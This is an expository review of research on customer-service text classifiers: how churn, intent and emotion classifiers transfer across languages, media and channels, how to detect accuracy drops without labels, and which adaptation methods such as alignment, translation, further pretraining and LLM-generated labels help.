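Abbet, M'hamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Churn Intent Detection in Multilingual Chatbot Conversations and Social Media*, trained classifiers to detect whether a customer intends to leave a phone company, which businesses call churn. The researchers worked at the Swiss telecom company Swisscom and the university EPFL. Their English tweets mentioned Verizon, AT&T or T-Mobile, and their German tweets mentioned companies such as O2 and Vodafone. There were 4,854 English tweets according to the counts per brand, and 4,339 German ones. (The text gives 4,339 for the English tweets too, probably by mistake.)

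The classifiers were small neural networks that used pretrained word vectors. For the version trained on both languages, the researchers first aligned the German word vectors with the English ones. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Trained on | English tweets | English chatbot messages | German tweets | German chatbot messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English tweets | 84.2 | 82.1 | not tested | not tested |
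| German tweets | not tested | not tested | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| Both | 85.9 | 84.4 | 78.1 | 73.6 |

The English classifier scored only 2.1 points lower on chatbot messages than on tweets, and the German one scored 7.6 points higher. Abbet and colleagues conclude that churn classifiers "generalize across media, but also across languages". There are several reasons to doubt that the result is so general.

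The chatbot messages came from a game. The researchers asked each player to type a sentence that did or did not express a wish to leave. A classifier trained on social media then guessed which it was, and the player marked the guess right or wrong. The researchers kept only the messages whose labels a second person agreed with. The players had no contract to cancel, were not replying to an agent, and wrote their sentences to fit a label. They may also have learned from the classifier's guesses which wording it recognised. Real customers are often less clear, so the game gives little idea of how the classifier would handle their messages.

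The test also used only 307 English and 334 German messages. At 82% accuracy on 307 messages, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way, and the margin for F1 is probably at least as large. The true loss in English could therefore be zero or about 6 points.

Churn messages were also more common in the chatbot data. They made up 19% of the English tweets and 39% of the English chatbot messages, and in German the share rose from 14% to 35%. A higher share of churn raises precision by itself, so it could account for several of the points that the German classifier gained. In English, the F1 scores were similar, but the kinds of errors changed. Precision fell from 87.7% to 79.0% despite the higher share of churn, while recall rose from 81.2% to 85.5%.

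Before training, Abbet and colleagues removed Twitter markers such as "RT", "#" and "@". They also replaced the name of the company concerned with "target" and the names of other companies with "competitor". Without the replacement, a message like "I want to switch to Vodafone" would be a case of concept shift, because it is bad news for O2 and good news for Vodafone. A company that wants similar results has to do the same with its own messages, which requires an up-to-date list of its competitors and their nicknames.

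The study doesn't test zero-shot transfer between languages either, because it didn't test an English-only classifier on German text. Adding English tweets to a training set of about 3,900 labelled German tweets raised the score on German tweets from 66.7 to 78.1, which supports adding English data to a German training set. On the German chatbot messages, adding English data made no clear difference.

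### From chat to posts

A company with a chat classifier needs to know about the opposite direction, from chat to other written text. The churn study provides some evidence, because one classifier scored well on both English tweets and English chatbot messages. The same wording must therefore usually call for the same label in both, at least once brand names are replaced. In the error bound by Ben-David and colleagues, this means that λ, the combined error of the best single classifier on both kinds of text, is probably small for this task.

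Training on chats wouldn't necessarily produce that classifier. A public post may contain sarcasm, hashtags or a joke for other readers, and a classifier can't learn to interpret these from chats that contain none of them. How well a classifier transfers can also depend on the direction, as it did between typed text and speech in the tests by Soltau and colleagues.

Churn may also be an unusually easy label to transfer, because a few phrases, such as "cancel my contract" or "switching to", identify many of the customers who are leaving. Annoyance has no such short list of phrases, and a label such as "fee dispute" depends on details that customers may describe differently in a post than in a conversation.

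### Direct tests on emails and forum posts

Two studies trained classifiers on spoken conversation and tested them on written text. Both classified sentences by speech act, also called dialogue act.

In *Semi-supervised Speech Act Recognition in Emails and Forums*, Jeong, Lin and Lee (2009) trained classifiers on English phone calls and meetings and tested them on 40 email threads and 100 threads from a TripAdvisor travel forum. They used 12 labels, such as yes-no question, statement and polite phrase, and left out labels that apply only to speech, such as backchannel. In *Adaptation of Hierarchical Structured Models for Speech Act Recognition in Asynchronous Conversation*, Mohiuddin, Nguyen and Joty (2019) trained neural networks on meetings alone. They combined the 12 labels into five and added a second forum, Qatar Living.

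The table compares classifiers trained on speech with classifiers trained on the kind of written text used in the test. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100, and the 2019 rows are for a neural network that also used the surrounding sentences.

| Study | Tested on | Trained on speech | Trained on the same kind of text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jeong and colleagues | Emails | 37.4 | 75.7 |
| Jeong and colleagues | TripAdvisor | 35.6 | 40.7 |
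| Mohiuddin and colleagues | Emails | 35.1 | 57.2 |
| Mohiuddin and colleagues | TripAdvisor | 64.4 | 68.4 |
| Mohiuddin and colleagues | Qatar Living | 50.2 | 60.8 |

Training on speech instead of forum posts lowered scores by 4 to 5 points on TripAdvisor in both studies, but by 22 to 38 points on emails. The amount of training data doesn't explain the drop on emails. In the 2019 study, the network trained on roughly 50,000 sentences from meetings did far worse on emails than the one trained on about 560 sentences from emails.

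In the 2009 study, the classifier trained on speech labelled about 79% of email sentences correctly, compared with 91% for the one trained on emails. The speech-trained classifier did much worse on the rarer acts, but much of this is not visible in the overall accuracy because most sentences are plain statements.

It isn't clear why emails were so much harder. Label shift, a change in how common each label is, doesn't seem to be the main reason. In the 2019 data, responses made up 16% of sentences in meetings and only 4% in emails, but they were even rarer on TripAdvisor, where the classifier did well. Both studies used the same collection of emails, from mailing lists of the web standards body W3C, so the email results may reflect the habits of one technical community.

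The type of model made a large difference on emails. A simpler network trained on meetings scored 46.7 on emails, almost 12 points more than the network in the table, although the two were less than 2 points apart on meetings. As with mBERT in Thai, the weaker network's score in the source setting did not indicate how poorly it would do in the new one.

Both studies are old, and current models would probably lose less performance because they are trained on huge amounts of email and forum text before they are trained on a label list. The 2019 networks had some of this advantage too, because their word vectors came partly from unlabelled W3C emails and posts on the two forums, but they still did badly on emails. The training data were speech, so part of the loss may come from the difference between speech and writing. A classifier trained on typed chats would avoid that part.

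### Emotion labels

Bostan and Klinger (2018), in *An Analysis of Annotated Corpora for Emotion Classification in Text*, trained a simple word-count emotion classifier on each of 12 text collections and tested it on the others. One collection was DailyDialog, a set of everyday English conversations. The rest included tweets, blogs, news headlines and fairy tales.

Classifiers generally scored lower when the training and test collections differed. Even so, DailyDialog was one of the better collections to train on for classifying the others. A classifier trained on blogs did better on DailyDialog than one trained on DailyDialog itself, so training on the same kind of text isn't always best. But emotions in DailyDialog were hard to classify even for the classifier trained on it, which had an F1 of 18 out of 100 for anger and 51 for joy.

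These results don't isolate the effect of the kind of text, because the collections also differed in how they were labelled. Experts labelled some, crowd workers labelled others, and one collection of tweets used the writers' own hashtags, such as "#anger", as labels. Similar vocabulary wasn't a good guide to how well a classifier transferred from one collection to another (the correlation was only 0.32). A company therefore can't assume that its classifier for upset customers will work on reviews just because the reviews mention the same products and problems.

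### Recent work and ordinary ticket accuracy

It is hard to find tests from 2025 or 2026 that train a classifier on customer-service chats and test it on emails, tickets or reviews, whether for intent, emotion or satisfaction. *Clinical Intent Extraction* (2026) reports a related test on medical text. The researchers trained a simple word-based classifier on four collections and tested it on a fifth, repeating this for each collection. The classifier averaged 68% accuracy at identifying the kind of request in a passage, compared with 75% when the training and test passages came from the same pool. Accuracy fell most on doctors' free-text notes and on dialogue, which the researchers attribute partly to differences in how common each kind of request was. Only one of the five collections was dialogue, so the test doesn't show how well a classifier trained on dialogue alone would label the notes.

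In earlier work at Microsoft, Deshmukh and Lee (2022) adapted dialogue models to detect what users want from an assistant in long email threads (*Adapting Task-Oriented Dialogue Models for Email Conversations*). They report that the adapted models did 45% better than general pretrained language models and 30% better than pretrained dialogue models. The smaller gap with the dialogue models suggests that training on dialogue helps with email but isn't enough.

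A classifier can have low accuracy on tickets even when it was trained on tickets. Narotamo, Aparício and colleagues (2023), in *Intent Detection at Scale*, trained XLM-R on about 359,000 real support tickets at Zendesk, which sells customer-service software. The tickets were in nine languages, with 683 possible intents. Accuracy on other tickets from the same collection was 65.7%, ranging by industry from 60.1% for e-commerce to 72.4% for software. Limiting the choices to intents relevant to each client raised overall accuracy to 67.1%. If a chat classifier scored 60% on tickets with this many intents, most of its errors might come from the difficulty of the task rather than the move from chat to tickets.

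## Can a drop be detected without labelled examples?

A company that starts using its English classifier on Spanish chats or phone calls soon has thousands of new messages, but usually no labels for them. It can still measure how confident the classifier is, how many messages the classifier rejects and how much the wording has changed. These signals often reveal a large drop in accuracy, but they miss errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. Any method that uses them to estimate accuracy also depends on assumptions that can't be checked without labels.

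### Confidence and rejection thresholds

Most classifiers convert their label scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The highest probability is the classifier's confidence in its answer. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the messages labelled with 80% confidence have the right label. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups messages by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. If a classifier is right on 90% of the messages it labels with about 95% confidence, the gap for that group is 5 points.

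A company can use the classifier's confidence to decide which messages go to a person. If 95% of labels with a confidence above 0.7 are right on labelled English chats, the company might let the classifier handle those messages and send the rest to staff. This threshold works in a target setting only if labels above 0.7 are right about as often there.

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, compared accuracy with confidence in 25 language models that return a probability for each option. The tasks included intent detection, topic classification and spotting harmful text, with matching items in 14 languages. Outside English, accuracy was 3.5 points lower on average, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 92.6% on average in the other languages and 90.0% in Tamil.

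Out of 1,000 English items, the models accepted about 850 and got about 43 of those wrong. In Tamil, they accepted about 800 and got 80 wrong. A company that watched only the share of messages going to staff would see it rise from 15% to 20%, which gives little warning that errors have almost doubled. The true gap may be larger, because language models had translated about a fifth of the non-English items, and the tested models did better on those than on human translations.

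Older models had similar problems. *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues, 2022) found that they were poorly calibrated in languages with little online text and in languages structurally unlike English.

However, average calibration doesn't always get worse. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, the commercial model that Iqbal and colleagues also used, on sentiment and emotion in regional languages of Indonesia. Its calibration error was no higher in these languages than in Indonesian, but its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. That separation matters more for a threshold. A classifier that gives every message a confidence of 80% and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can pick out its errors. Du and colleagues also found that the chance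 of a right answer having a higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 89.5% in English to 85.3% in Tamil.

A threshold can also fail while the classifier still ranks texts well, because the scores can all shift in the same direction. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a detector that looked strong when judged by its ranking of human and machine-written texts, but at a usable threshold labelled most human texts from unfamiliar domains as machine-written.

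*Shared Doubt* (2026) found that calibration learned in one language carried over best to languages in which the model was about equally accurate. This is little help to a company that wants to use confidence to detect a drop in accuracy.

### When new wording looks like an unknown request

Many systems also use a threshold to reject out-of-scope messages. Khosla and Gangadharaiah's benchmark, which keeps the same intents but takes the wording from other datasets, shows how this can fail.

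One of the methods tested uses distance instead of probability. The training messages for each intent form a cluster of vectors, and the method measures how far a new message lies from the nearest cluster, allowing for the cluster's shape. It rejects messages beyond a cutoff chosen using labelled messages from the source setting. When the wording changed, its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 86.9%, and its macro-F1 over all classes, including "out of scope", fell from 92.4 to 73.2 out of 100.

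The 8-point drop in accuracy greatly understates the loss on valid messages. The classifier must have labelled the 1,000 out-of-scope messages the same way in both tests, so the roughly 118 extra errors were all among the 420 valid messages, affecting more than a quarter of that group.

The cutoff also explains the jump from 2 errors to 24 on the reworded date questions. Without it, a message is classified as "date" if it is closer to that intent than to any other. The cutoff adds a requirement that the message be close to the training examples, which unfamiliar wording can prevent. These counts come from a single training run, so they illustrate the problem but give only a rough idea of its size.

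The drop was usually smaller when the classifiers had trained on few examples. With five examples per intent instead of 100, the distance method's macro-F1 fell by about 16 points rather than 19. On the easier of the two benchmarks, the five-example version barely changed (73.8 to 73.7), while the fully trained version fell from 92.3 to 84.5. Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that classifiers trained on less data fit its wording less closely. But the fully trained versions still scored higher on the new wording in both benchmarks, so training on less data doesn't solve the problem. One method that learns a boundary around each intent did worse with five examples, falling from 80.4 to 57.0.

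A company can monitor the rejection rate without labels, and a sudden rise is a good reason to investigate. The rate alone can't show whether customers are asking for new things or for the same things in new words, so someone has to read some of the rejected messages to find out.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of a classifier's accuracy in a new setting is its average confidence there, which is too high if it is overconfident. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed an alternative, average thresholded confidence, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*.

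Suppose a company's classifier is right on 920 of 1,000 labelled English test chats and wrong on 80. The company picks a confidence threshold, say 0.62, so that exactly 80 of these chats score below it. It then runs the classifier on 1,000 unlabelled Spanish chats. If 150 score below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

The 80 English chats below the threshold may include some that the classifier got right. The method only needs the number of right answers below the threshold to equal the number of wrong answers above it, so that the two cancel out. In the table's invented example, this holds for English but may or may not hold for Spanish.

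| | English | Spanish, estimate correct | Spanish, confidently wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.62 and right | 885 | 780 | 680 |
| Above 0.62 and wrong | 35 | 70 | 170 |
| Below 0.62 and right | 35 | 70 | 70 |
| Below 0.62 and wrong | 45 | 80 | 80 |
| Estimated accuracy | 92% | 85% | 85% |
| True accuracy | 92% | 85% | 75% |

In the last column, 100 customers use "cancelar" to call off an order, and the classifier confidently labels all of these messages as contract cancellations. The estimate stays at 85% because it depends only on confidence, which is the same in both Spanish columns.

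Garg and colleagues measured how far the estimates were from the true accuracy. After calibration on source data, the average error was about 1.6 points on Amazon reviews and 7 points on online comments, compared with 2.4 and 11 points for average confidence. The classifiers for both datasets used a small English encoder, so the results don't cover a change of language or a move from chat to phone.

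The method did worst on images of new subtypes of familiar classes, where its average error ranged from about 7 to 20 points. The equivalent in customer service might be a classifier that learned "delivery problem" from complaints about parcels and now receives complaints about furniture deliveries.

Garg and colleagues also studied a simplified classifier that uses one reliable cue and one unreliable cue, such as the "Order no." that a chat window inserts. They proved that the method estimates accuracy correctly when only the unreliable cue changes. But it overestimates accuracy if the strongest examples of the reliable cue disappear.

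No refinement can remove this kind of failure entirely. Garg and colleagues prove that a company can work out accuracy from unlabelled messages only if an assumption about the shift already fixes how likely each label is for each message. The same unlabelled messages can imply one accuracy under covariate shift and another under label shift, and a company often can't tell which it faces. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related limit for thresholds set separately for each class. More unlabelled messages would show more exactly what customers write, but wouldn't reveal the correct labels.

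### Newer estimates

Researchers have since proposed many other methods, most of which assume that the correct label for a given input stays the same, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). Methods that assume this can miss concept shift, in which the correct label changes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that estimates based on confidence fail when a model still assigns high confidence to answers that have become wrong.

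Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, ask only whether accuracy has fallen by more than an agreed margin. They train a small model on labelled source data to predict, from 12 measures of the classifier's output, whether each answer is right. They then compare the model's average prediction for the source test set with its average for the new data. If a statistical test shows that the new average is not lower by more than the margin, they report the classifier as suitable. Otherwise, they report the result as "inconclusive".

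In nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, the filter never approved a classifier whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. The only text task was detecting toxic comments, and its new data came from the same source as the training data. The method handles covariate shift but not label shift.

The check also has no guaranteed error rate unless the small model's predictions are calibrated in the target setting. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small sample there and using it to correct the margin, which means the check then needs some labels. If the company allows a 3-point drop but the small model overestimates target accuracy by 5 points, the estimated accuracy must be 2 points higher than in English for the classifier to pass.

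Other methods have been tested mostly on data unlike customer messages:

- *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines confidence with how widely a classifier's predictions are spread over the classes. A narrow spread can be a sign of failure, but it could also mean that most customers really are asking about parcels.
- *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) follows gradual changes and requests labels when its estimate becomes uncertain. Customers' wording may change gradually over a year, but a launch in Mexico is sudden.
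- *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates a language model's confidence by checking whether its repeated answers agree. When the language of maths problems changed, calibration error was 0.08, against 0.14 for the model's raw probabilities. A model that misreads "cancelar" the same way every time would still look reliable.
- *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) adjusts confidence separately for each class. In one test on heart images from the two rarest classes, its estimates were off by 3.3 points on average, about the same as average thresholded confidence (3.2).

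Without labelled examples, a company could still test whether the messages have changed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that covariate shift, a change in the inputs, can be detected without labels, but concept shift, a change in how inputs relate to the correct labels, cannot. Even a correct alarm may not be useful, because moving from English to Spanish will always trigger it. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that methods for detecting a shift don't account for how much it affects performance.

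### Checking the language first

A company can avoid some of these problems without labels for the task by identifying the language of each message and sending only English ones to the classifier. But this filter excludes all other languages alike, although the models that Du and colleagues tested lost only 1.6 points in Malay and 7.8 in Tamil. It also lets through English emails, phone transcripts and unfamiliar dialects, where the classifier may do badly for other reasons. Messages that mix English and Spanish have no single correct language label.

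The gate can also lose accuracy on phone calls. *Acoustic Domain Shift in Spoken Language Identification* (Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that recognises 126 languages from speech. The system identified the language correctly in 96.4% of clean recordings, but in only 79.1% with other voices in the background and 71.4% after compression with the LPC10 speech codec.

LPC10 compresses speech far more than ordinary phone lines do, so a normal call should reduce accuracy less. Telling English from all other languages is also easier than choosing among 126 languages. Retraining on compressed recordings raised accuracy on such recordings to 92.2% but lowered accuracy on recordings with background voices to 68.0%. A company therefore has to test its gate on its own phone audio.

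### A separate threshold for each language

A company can give each language its own confidence threshold instead of blocking other languages. LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, does this in its *turn detector*, a classifier that predicts whether a caller has finished speaking. According to its documentation, each of the 14 supported languages has a calibrated threshold. The system picks the threshold for the language that the speech recogniser detects, so it uses the wrong threshold if the recogniser misidentifies the language. Without a separate speech recogniser, it uses the English threshold.

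Setting a separate threshold for each language can equalise one kind of error while leaving another uneven. In LiveKit's *Improved end-of-turn model cuts Voice AI interruptions 39%*, an older, text-based version of the model recognised 99.3% of finished turns in every language. It wrongly treated 13.0% of unfinished turns as finished in English, 14.9% in Italian and 3.7% in Hindi. The model would therefore interrupt Italian-speaking callers in about four times as many unfinished turns as Hindi-speaking callers.

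No threshold can recover information that the input lacks. LiveKit's *Solving end-of-turn detection* gives the example of a caller who orders a pizza and pauses. The transcript is the same whether or not the caller is about to add garlic bread, although the tone of voice may differ. LiveKit's newer model uses the audio for this reason. In a forum thread with the same title, a user was warned that behaviour in unsupported languages is not guaranteed.

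Setting a threshold for a new language takes labelled examples, though not many. Du and colleagues aimed for 95% accuracy on accepted answers and reached 93.7% with 50 labelled items per language, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500. The larger burden is the staff time needed to handle items the models don't accept. Restoring 95% accuracy meant accepting only 73% of items on average outside English and 60% in Tamil. Staff would have to handle about 400 of every 1,000 Tamil messages, compared with 150 in English.

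### Language models as judges

A company without labels could also ask a large language model to label a sample of the new messages, then count how often the classifier agrees. Agreement equals accuracy only if the language model is always right. Suppose the classifier is right on 85% of messages and the language model on 90%. If they never make errors on the same messages, they agree on 75%. If the classifier gives the same wrong label to every message the language model gets wrong, they agree on 95%. The company can't tell from the agreement rate how many errors the two models share, and models that learned from similar text may well share some.

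A judge can also be less reliable in one language than in another. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, tested this at the customer-service software company Zendesk. Six language models wrote customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same instructions, and GPT-5 mini rated 100 dialogues per model in each language. If the judge works equally well in all three languages, and the models' relative quality doesn't depend on the language, their ranking should stay about the same.

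The rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were mostly stable, but the ranking changed a great deal on the task closest to classification, in which the judge had to work out from a dialogue the settings used to generate it. In Estonian, the judge scored 0.62 on dialogues by GPT-4.1 mini and 0.36 on those by Llama 3.3 70B. In Finnish, it scored 0.34 on the GPT-4.1 mini dialogues and 0.62 on the Llama ones.

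Chung and Freienthal also report that the rankings for coherence had almost no correlation across languages, but this fits poorly with the average scores in their paper. Apart from a tie in Hungarian, only one pair of models swaps places in those averages between any two of the three languages. The evidence that coherence ratings fail to transfer is therefore weak.

Even the large changes may come from differences in the dialogues rather than from the judge. Each model wrote new dialogues in each language, so Llama may have followed its instructions better in Finnish than in Estonian. Chung and Freienthal acknowledge that they can't rule out such differences in quality. Estonian readers also found many of the dialogues unnatural, with phrases that seemed translated from English.

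Using a different judge model may not reveal a problem. Six judge models gave nearly identical results on the Finnish dialogues, which could mean that they were all right or that they all made the same errors. Chung and Freienthal recommend comparing the judge with about 100 expert-labelled examples in the target language. A company could use the same examples to test its classifier directly.

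## How much can adaptation recover?

Adaptation can recover a lot of accuracy, but a method that works for one kind of change may do little for another. In a 2023 study at Walmart, training on US English chats helped with Canadian chats, and aligning Spanish with English helped with Mexican chats. Neither did much for phone calls, where extra labelled examples made the most difference. The language models of 2025 and 2026 can handle some label lists without being trained on them, but they still gain a lot from a company's own labelled examples.

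### One English source and three targets

In 2023, Kumar, Bansal and colleagues adapted one English chat model to a new country, a new language and a new channel (*Building a Few-Shot Cross-Domain Multilingual NLU Model for Customer Care*). Their source data were about 37,300 problem descriptions that US customers typed to a chatbot, labelled using a set of 26 intents. The target data were Canadian chats in English, Mexican chats in Spanish, and speech-recogniser transcripts from an automated US phone menu.

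The researchers first fine-tuned mBERT on the US chats so that its vectors separated the intents. They also penalised correlations between the numbers in the vectors, which added at most about one point of accuracy in the five-example tests below.

Next, they aligned Spanish with English. They translated US chats into Spanish and trained a smaller multilingual encoder to copy the tuned model's vectors. If T(*e*) is the tuned model's vector for an English message *e*, and S(*e*) and S(*f*) are the smaller encoder's vectors for that message and its Spanish translation *f*, training minimises the average of

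(T(*e*) − S(*e*))² + (T(*e*) − S(*f*))²

This pulls both versions of the message towards the same point. The translated pairs need no intent labels.

Finally, they fitted a simple classifier to the vectors of a few labelled messages from each target setting. Five examples per intent came to 105 messages for Canada, 80 for Mexico and 70 for the phone menu. The table gives percent accuracy with five examples.

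| Encoder | Canadian English chat | Mexican Spanish chat | US phone menu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best general-purpose model | 56.3 | 57.4 | 68.1 |
| Tuned on US English chat | 70.1 | 58.7 | 68.9 |
| Also aligned with translated pairs | 70.0 | 77.4 | 69.2 |

The three datasets have 21, 16 and 14 intents, so scores are comparable only within a column. The 77.4% for Mexico doesn't mean that Spanish was easier than English.

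Tuning on US chats raised accuracy on Canadian chats by 14 points, and alignment with Spanish made no difference there. For Mexican chats, tuning on English alone was barely better than the general-purpose model, but alignment added almost 19 points.

Tuning on English can improve results in Spanish. It raised plain mBERT's score on the Mexican chats by 45 points, from 13.6%. With two examples per intent, the English-tuned model scored 55.3% in Spanish, compared with 33.9% for the best general-purpose model. The general-purpose model in the table was a strong competitor because it had already been trained on translated sentences.

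Alignment's success seems to conflict with Veitsman and colleagues' finding that bringing languages closer together doesn't reliably improve classification. Alignment may have worked in Walmart's case because the encoder copied vectors that already separated customer-service intents, using text from the same company.

On phone-menu transcripts, both versions were only about a point better than the general-purpose model. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is because the transcripts are short and broken. More labelled examples helped much more, as the results for the aligned model show:

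| Examples per intent | Canadian English chat | Mexican Spanish chat | US phone menu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 69.7 | 70.1 | 58.6 |
| 5 | 70.0 | 77.4 | 69.2 |
| 10 | 68.2 | 78.6 | 70.4 |
| 20 | 69.7 | 79.1 | 76.5 |

Increasing the number of labelled phone messages from 28 to 280 raised accuracy by 18 points. The best general-purpose model also reached 74.6% with 20 examples per intent, so most of the accuracy on phone input came from the labels rather than the US chats. Extra labels didn't help for Canada. A company with a limited labelling budget might therefore gain more from labelling calls than from labelling chats in a language its classifier already handles.

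The study can't show what share of the lost accuracy the company recovered, because it has no results for a classifier trained on plenty of local data or for one trained without target labels. The Canadian collection contains only 1,025 messages, so differences of two or three points there could be due to chance. Current encoders perform better than mBERT before tuning, so tuning would probably improve them less.

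### Translating the training data or the messages

A company can also use translation more directly. It can translate its labelled English messages into Spanish and train a classifier on them, or translate each incoming Spanish message into English and keep the existing classifier.

The training data only has to be translated once, and the classifier then learns from words in the target language. Schuster and colleagues found that translating the training data worked best when there were no labelled examples in the target language. In Majewska and colleagues' Russian tests, mBERT trained on machine translations was nine points more accurate than mBERT trained on English, assuming both tests used the same dialogues, but it was still wrong two times out of three.

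Translating incoming messages requires no retraining, but it adds a delay and a possible source of error to every message. When Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues ran an English-trained classifier on translated support chats, it clearly improved only at judging whether a message was correctly written. Translation software tends to correct grammar, so that label is a poor test of whether translation helps. Labat and colleagues' emotion classifiers scored nearly the same on Dutch chats and their English translations, which is more encouraging, although people had corrected those translations.

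Translation software now covers some languages with very little online text. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026), two native speakers of Wolof, the main common language of Senegal, rated 50 sentences that Google Translate had translated from English. The average score for correct meaning was 4.59 out of 5. The sentences came from a standard translation benchmark, so misspelled or mixed-language chat messages would probably be harder to translate. Incoming messages would also need to be translated from Wolof into English, the opposite of the direction tested.

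Neither approach helps when two companies use different labelling rules.

### Further pretraining on customer-service text

An encoder learns language mostly by predicting hidden words in unlabelled text. Further pretraining continues this training on text closer to the text the classifier will label. A company with a large archive of chats can do this without labelling them, then fine-tune the encoder on whatever labelled examples it has.

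Wang and colleagues continued BERT's pretraining on about 40 million English customer-service chats. They then trained it to detect when a chatbot couldn't solve a problem and should pass the customer to a person. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 100. For return requests, the further pretraining raised the score from 40.1 to 52.1 with 5% of the labelled data, but only from 56.6 to 59.9 with all of it.

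Even 5% of the labelled data was about 1,500 conversations, many more than the handful per intent in the Walmart tests. For each of three kinds of request, the further-pretrained model trained on a fifth of the labels roughly matched ordinary BERT trained on all of them, so further pretraining can save a lot of labelling. It made almost no difference to the simpler task of finding names and other personal details in single turns, where it raised F1 from 90.3 to 90.7. All the tests used English chats from the same company, so they don't show whether the benefit carries over to another language or channel.

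Hadifar, Labat and colleagues tested the idea in several languages in *A Million Tweets Are Worth a Few Points* (2021). They continued XLM-R's pretraining on 865,000 customer-service tweets in English, French, Dutch and German, then fine-tuned it separately for each task. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Task | Without further pretraining | With further pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French complaints | 46.2 | 61.9 |
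| English churn | 75.3 | 83.7 |
| English complaints | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Dutch, whether a customer expresses emotion | 72.9 | 74.2 |
| German, positive, negative or neutral | 76.1 | 78.7 |
| German, relevant or irrelevant | 91.6 | 92.7 |

The largest gain was on the French test, where accuracy rose from 54% to 62%. This is less impressive than it looks, because the test had only 200 conversations and always choosing the more common label would have scored 56%. For churn, a simple word-count classifier already scored 80.1, and BERTweet, an encoder pretrained on English tweets, scored 90.0 without further pretraining. If an encoder already exists for the right language and kind of text, using it may be easier and work better than adapting another one.

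Hadifar and colleagues found that further pretraining worked better on text in several languages than in one. Performance dropped when they used only one language and tested in another, such as pretraining in Dutch and testing in English. A company that continues pretraining on Spanish chats alone should therefore check that its classifier's accuracy in English hasn't fallen.

Some languages don't have enough text for continued pretraining. Lecorvé and colleagues could collect only 13 million tokens of raw Wolof. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Wolof instructions and examples scored 0.26 on understanding, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the maximum. When they first continued its pretraining on the raw text, it scored 0.22.

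### Labels from a language model

If a company has plenty of target messages but no time to label them, a language model can supply the labels to train a smaller, cheaper classifier. Liu, Tan and colleagues did this in *Balancing Accuracy and Efficiency in Multi-Turn Intent Classification for LLM-Powered Dialog Systems* (2026), using customer messages from a large e-commerce platform in eight markets, including Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand. People had already labelled about 680,000 single messages, but the company had little training data for conversations in which the last message makes sense only with the earlier ones.

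The messages in these conversations came from real chat logs. Only the labels were artificial, although the researchers call the conversations synthetic. For each conversation, they retrieved similar messages that people had labelled and gave them as examples to Vicuna-13B, a language model from 2023. They asked the model for the intent of the last message three times, with the examples in a different order each time, and kept the conversation only if all three answers agreed, which removed about 12% of the conversations. They then trained a small classifier on the remaining conversations and the existing single messages.

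Average accuracy on conversations labelled by people was 66.4%, up from 61.0% with a method that selects one earlier message and adds it to the last one. It rose by 10 points in Singapore and 9 in Taiwan, but only half a point in the Philippines. Without the agreement check, the average was 65.3%.

These gains came even though the labels that passed the check were right only about 69% of the time on the test conversations. The small classifier may have worked despite the errors because it was also trained on labels that people had assigned. In a live test with more than 108,000 sessions per group, the resolution rate rose by 0.78% and customer satisfaction by 1.39%, which were small but statistically significant improvements.

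Each market already had at least 31,000 messages labelled by local staff, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work for a company that has only English labels.

Liu and colleagues also tried an easier change with a language model fine-tuned for Indonesian customers. When it output intent names in English instead of Indonesian, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 55.0%. Its pretraining data probably contained much more English than Indonesian. The model was still less accurate than the small classifier, which scored 65.3% on Indonesian conversations.

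### Adapting the speech recogniser

For phone calls, a company can train the classifier on transcripts produced by a speech recogniser, or improve the transcripts. Adapting a speech recogniser usually requires recordings or transcripts from the new business, which a company opening a phone line doesn't have. In *No Audio, No Transcripts, No Problem*, Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2026) adapted a recogniser using only written documents, such as descriptions of products and policies.

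Their recogniser passes speech through an encoder to a language model, which generates the transcript. The researchers used another language model to turn the documents into imitation phone calls, with hesitations, repetitions and numbers spelled out as words. They corrupted this text and trained the recogniser's language model to restore it. They also kept training on older recordings and transcripts so that the recogniser kept its ability to match sounds to words.

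The table gives word error rates in percent for real customer-service calls. The last column shows the rates after adaptation on human transcripts of calls from the same business area, which this method is meant to replace.

| Business area | No adaptation | Sentences from documents | Imitation calls | Real transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telecoms | 20.12 | 19.19 | 17.86 | 17.61 |
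| Retail | 20.48 | 18.79 | 17.18 | 17.59 |
| Healthcare | 6.85 | 7.63 | 6.29 | 6.13 |

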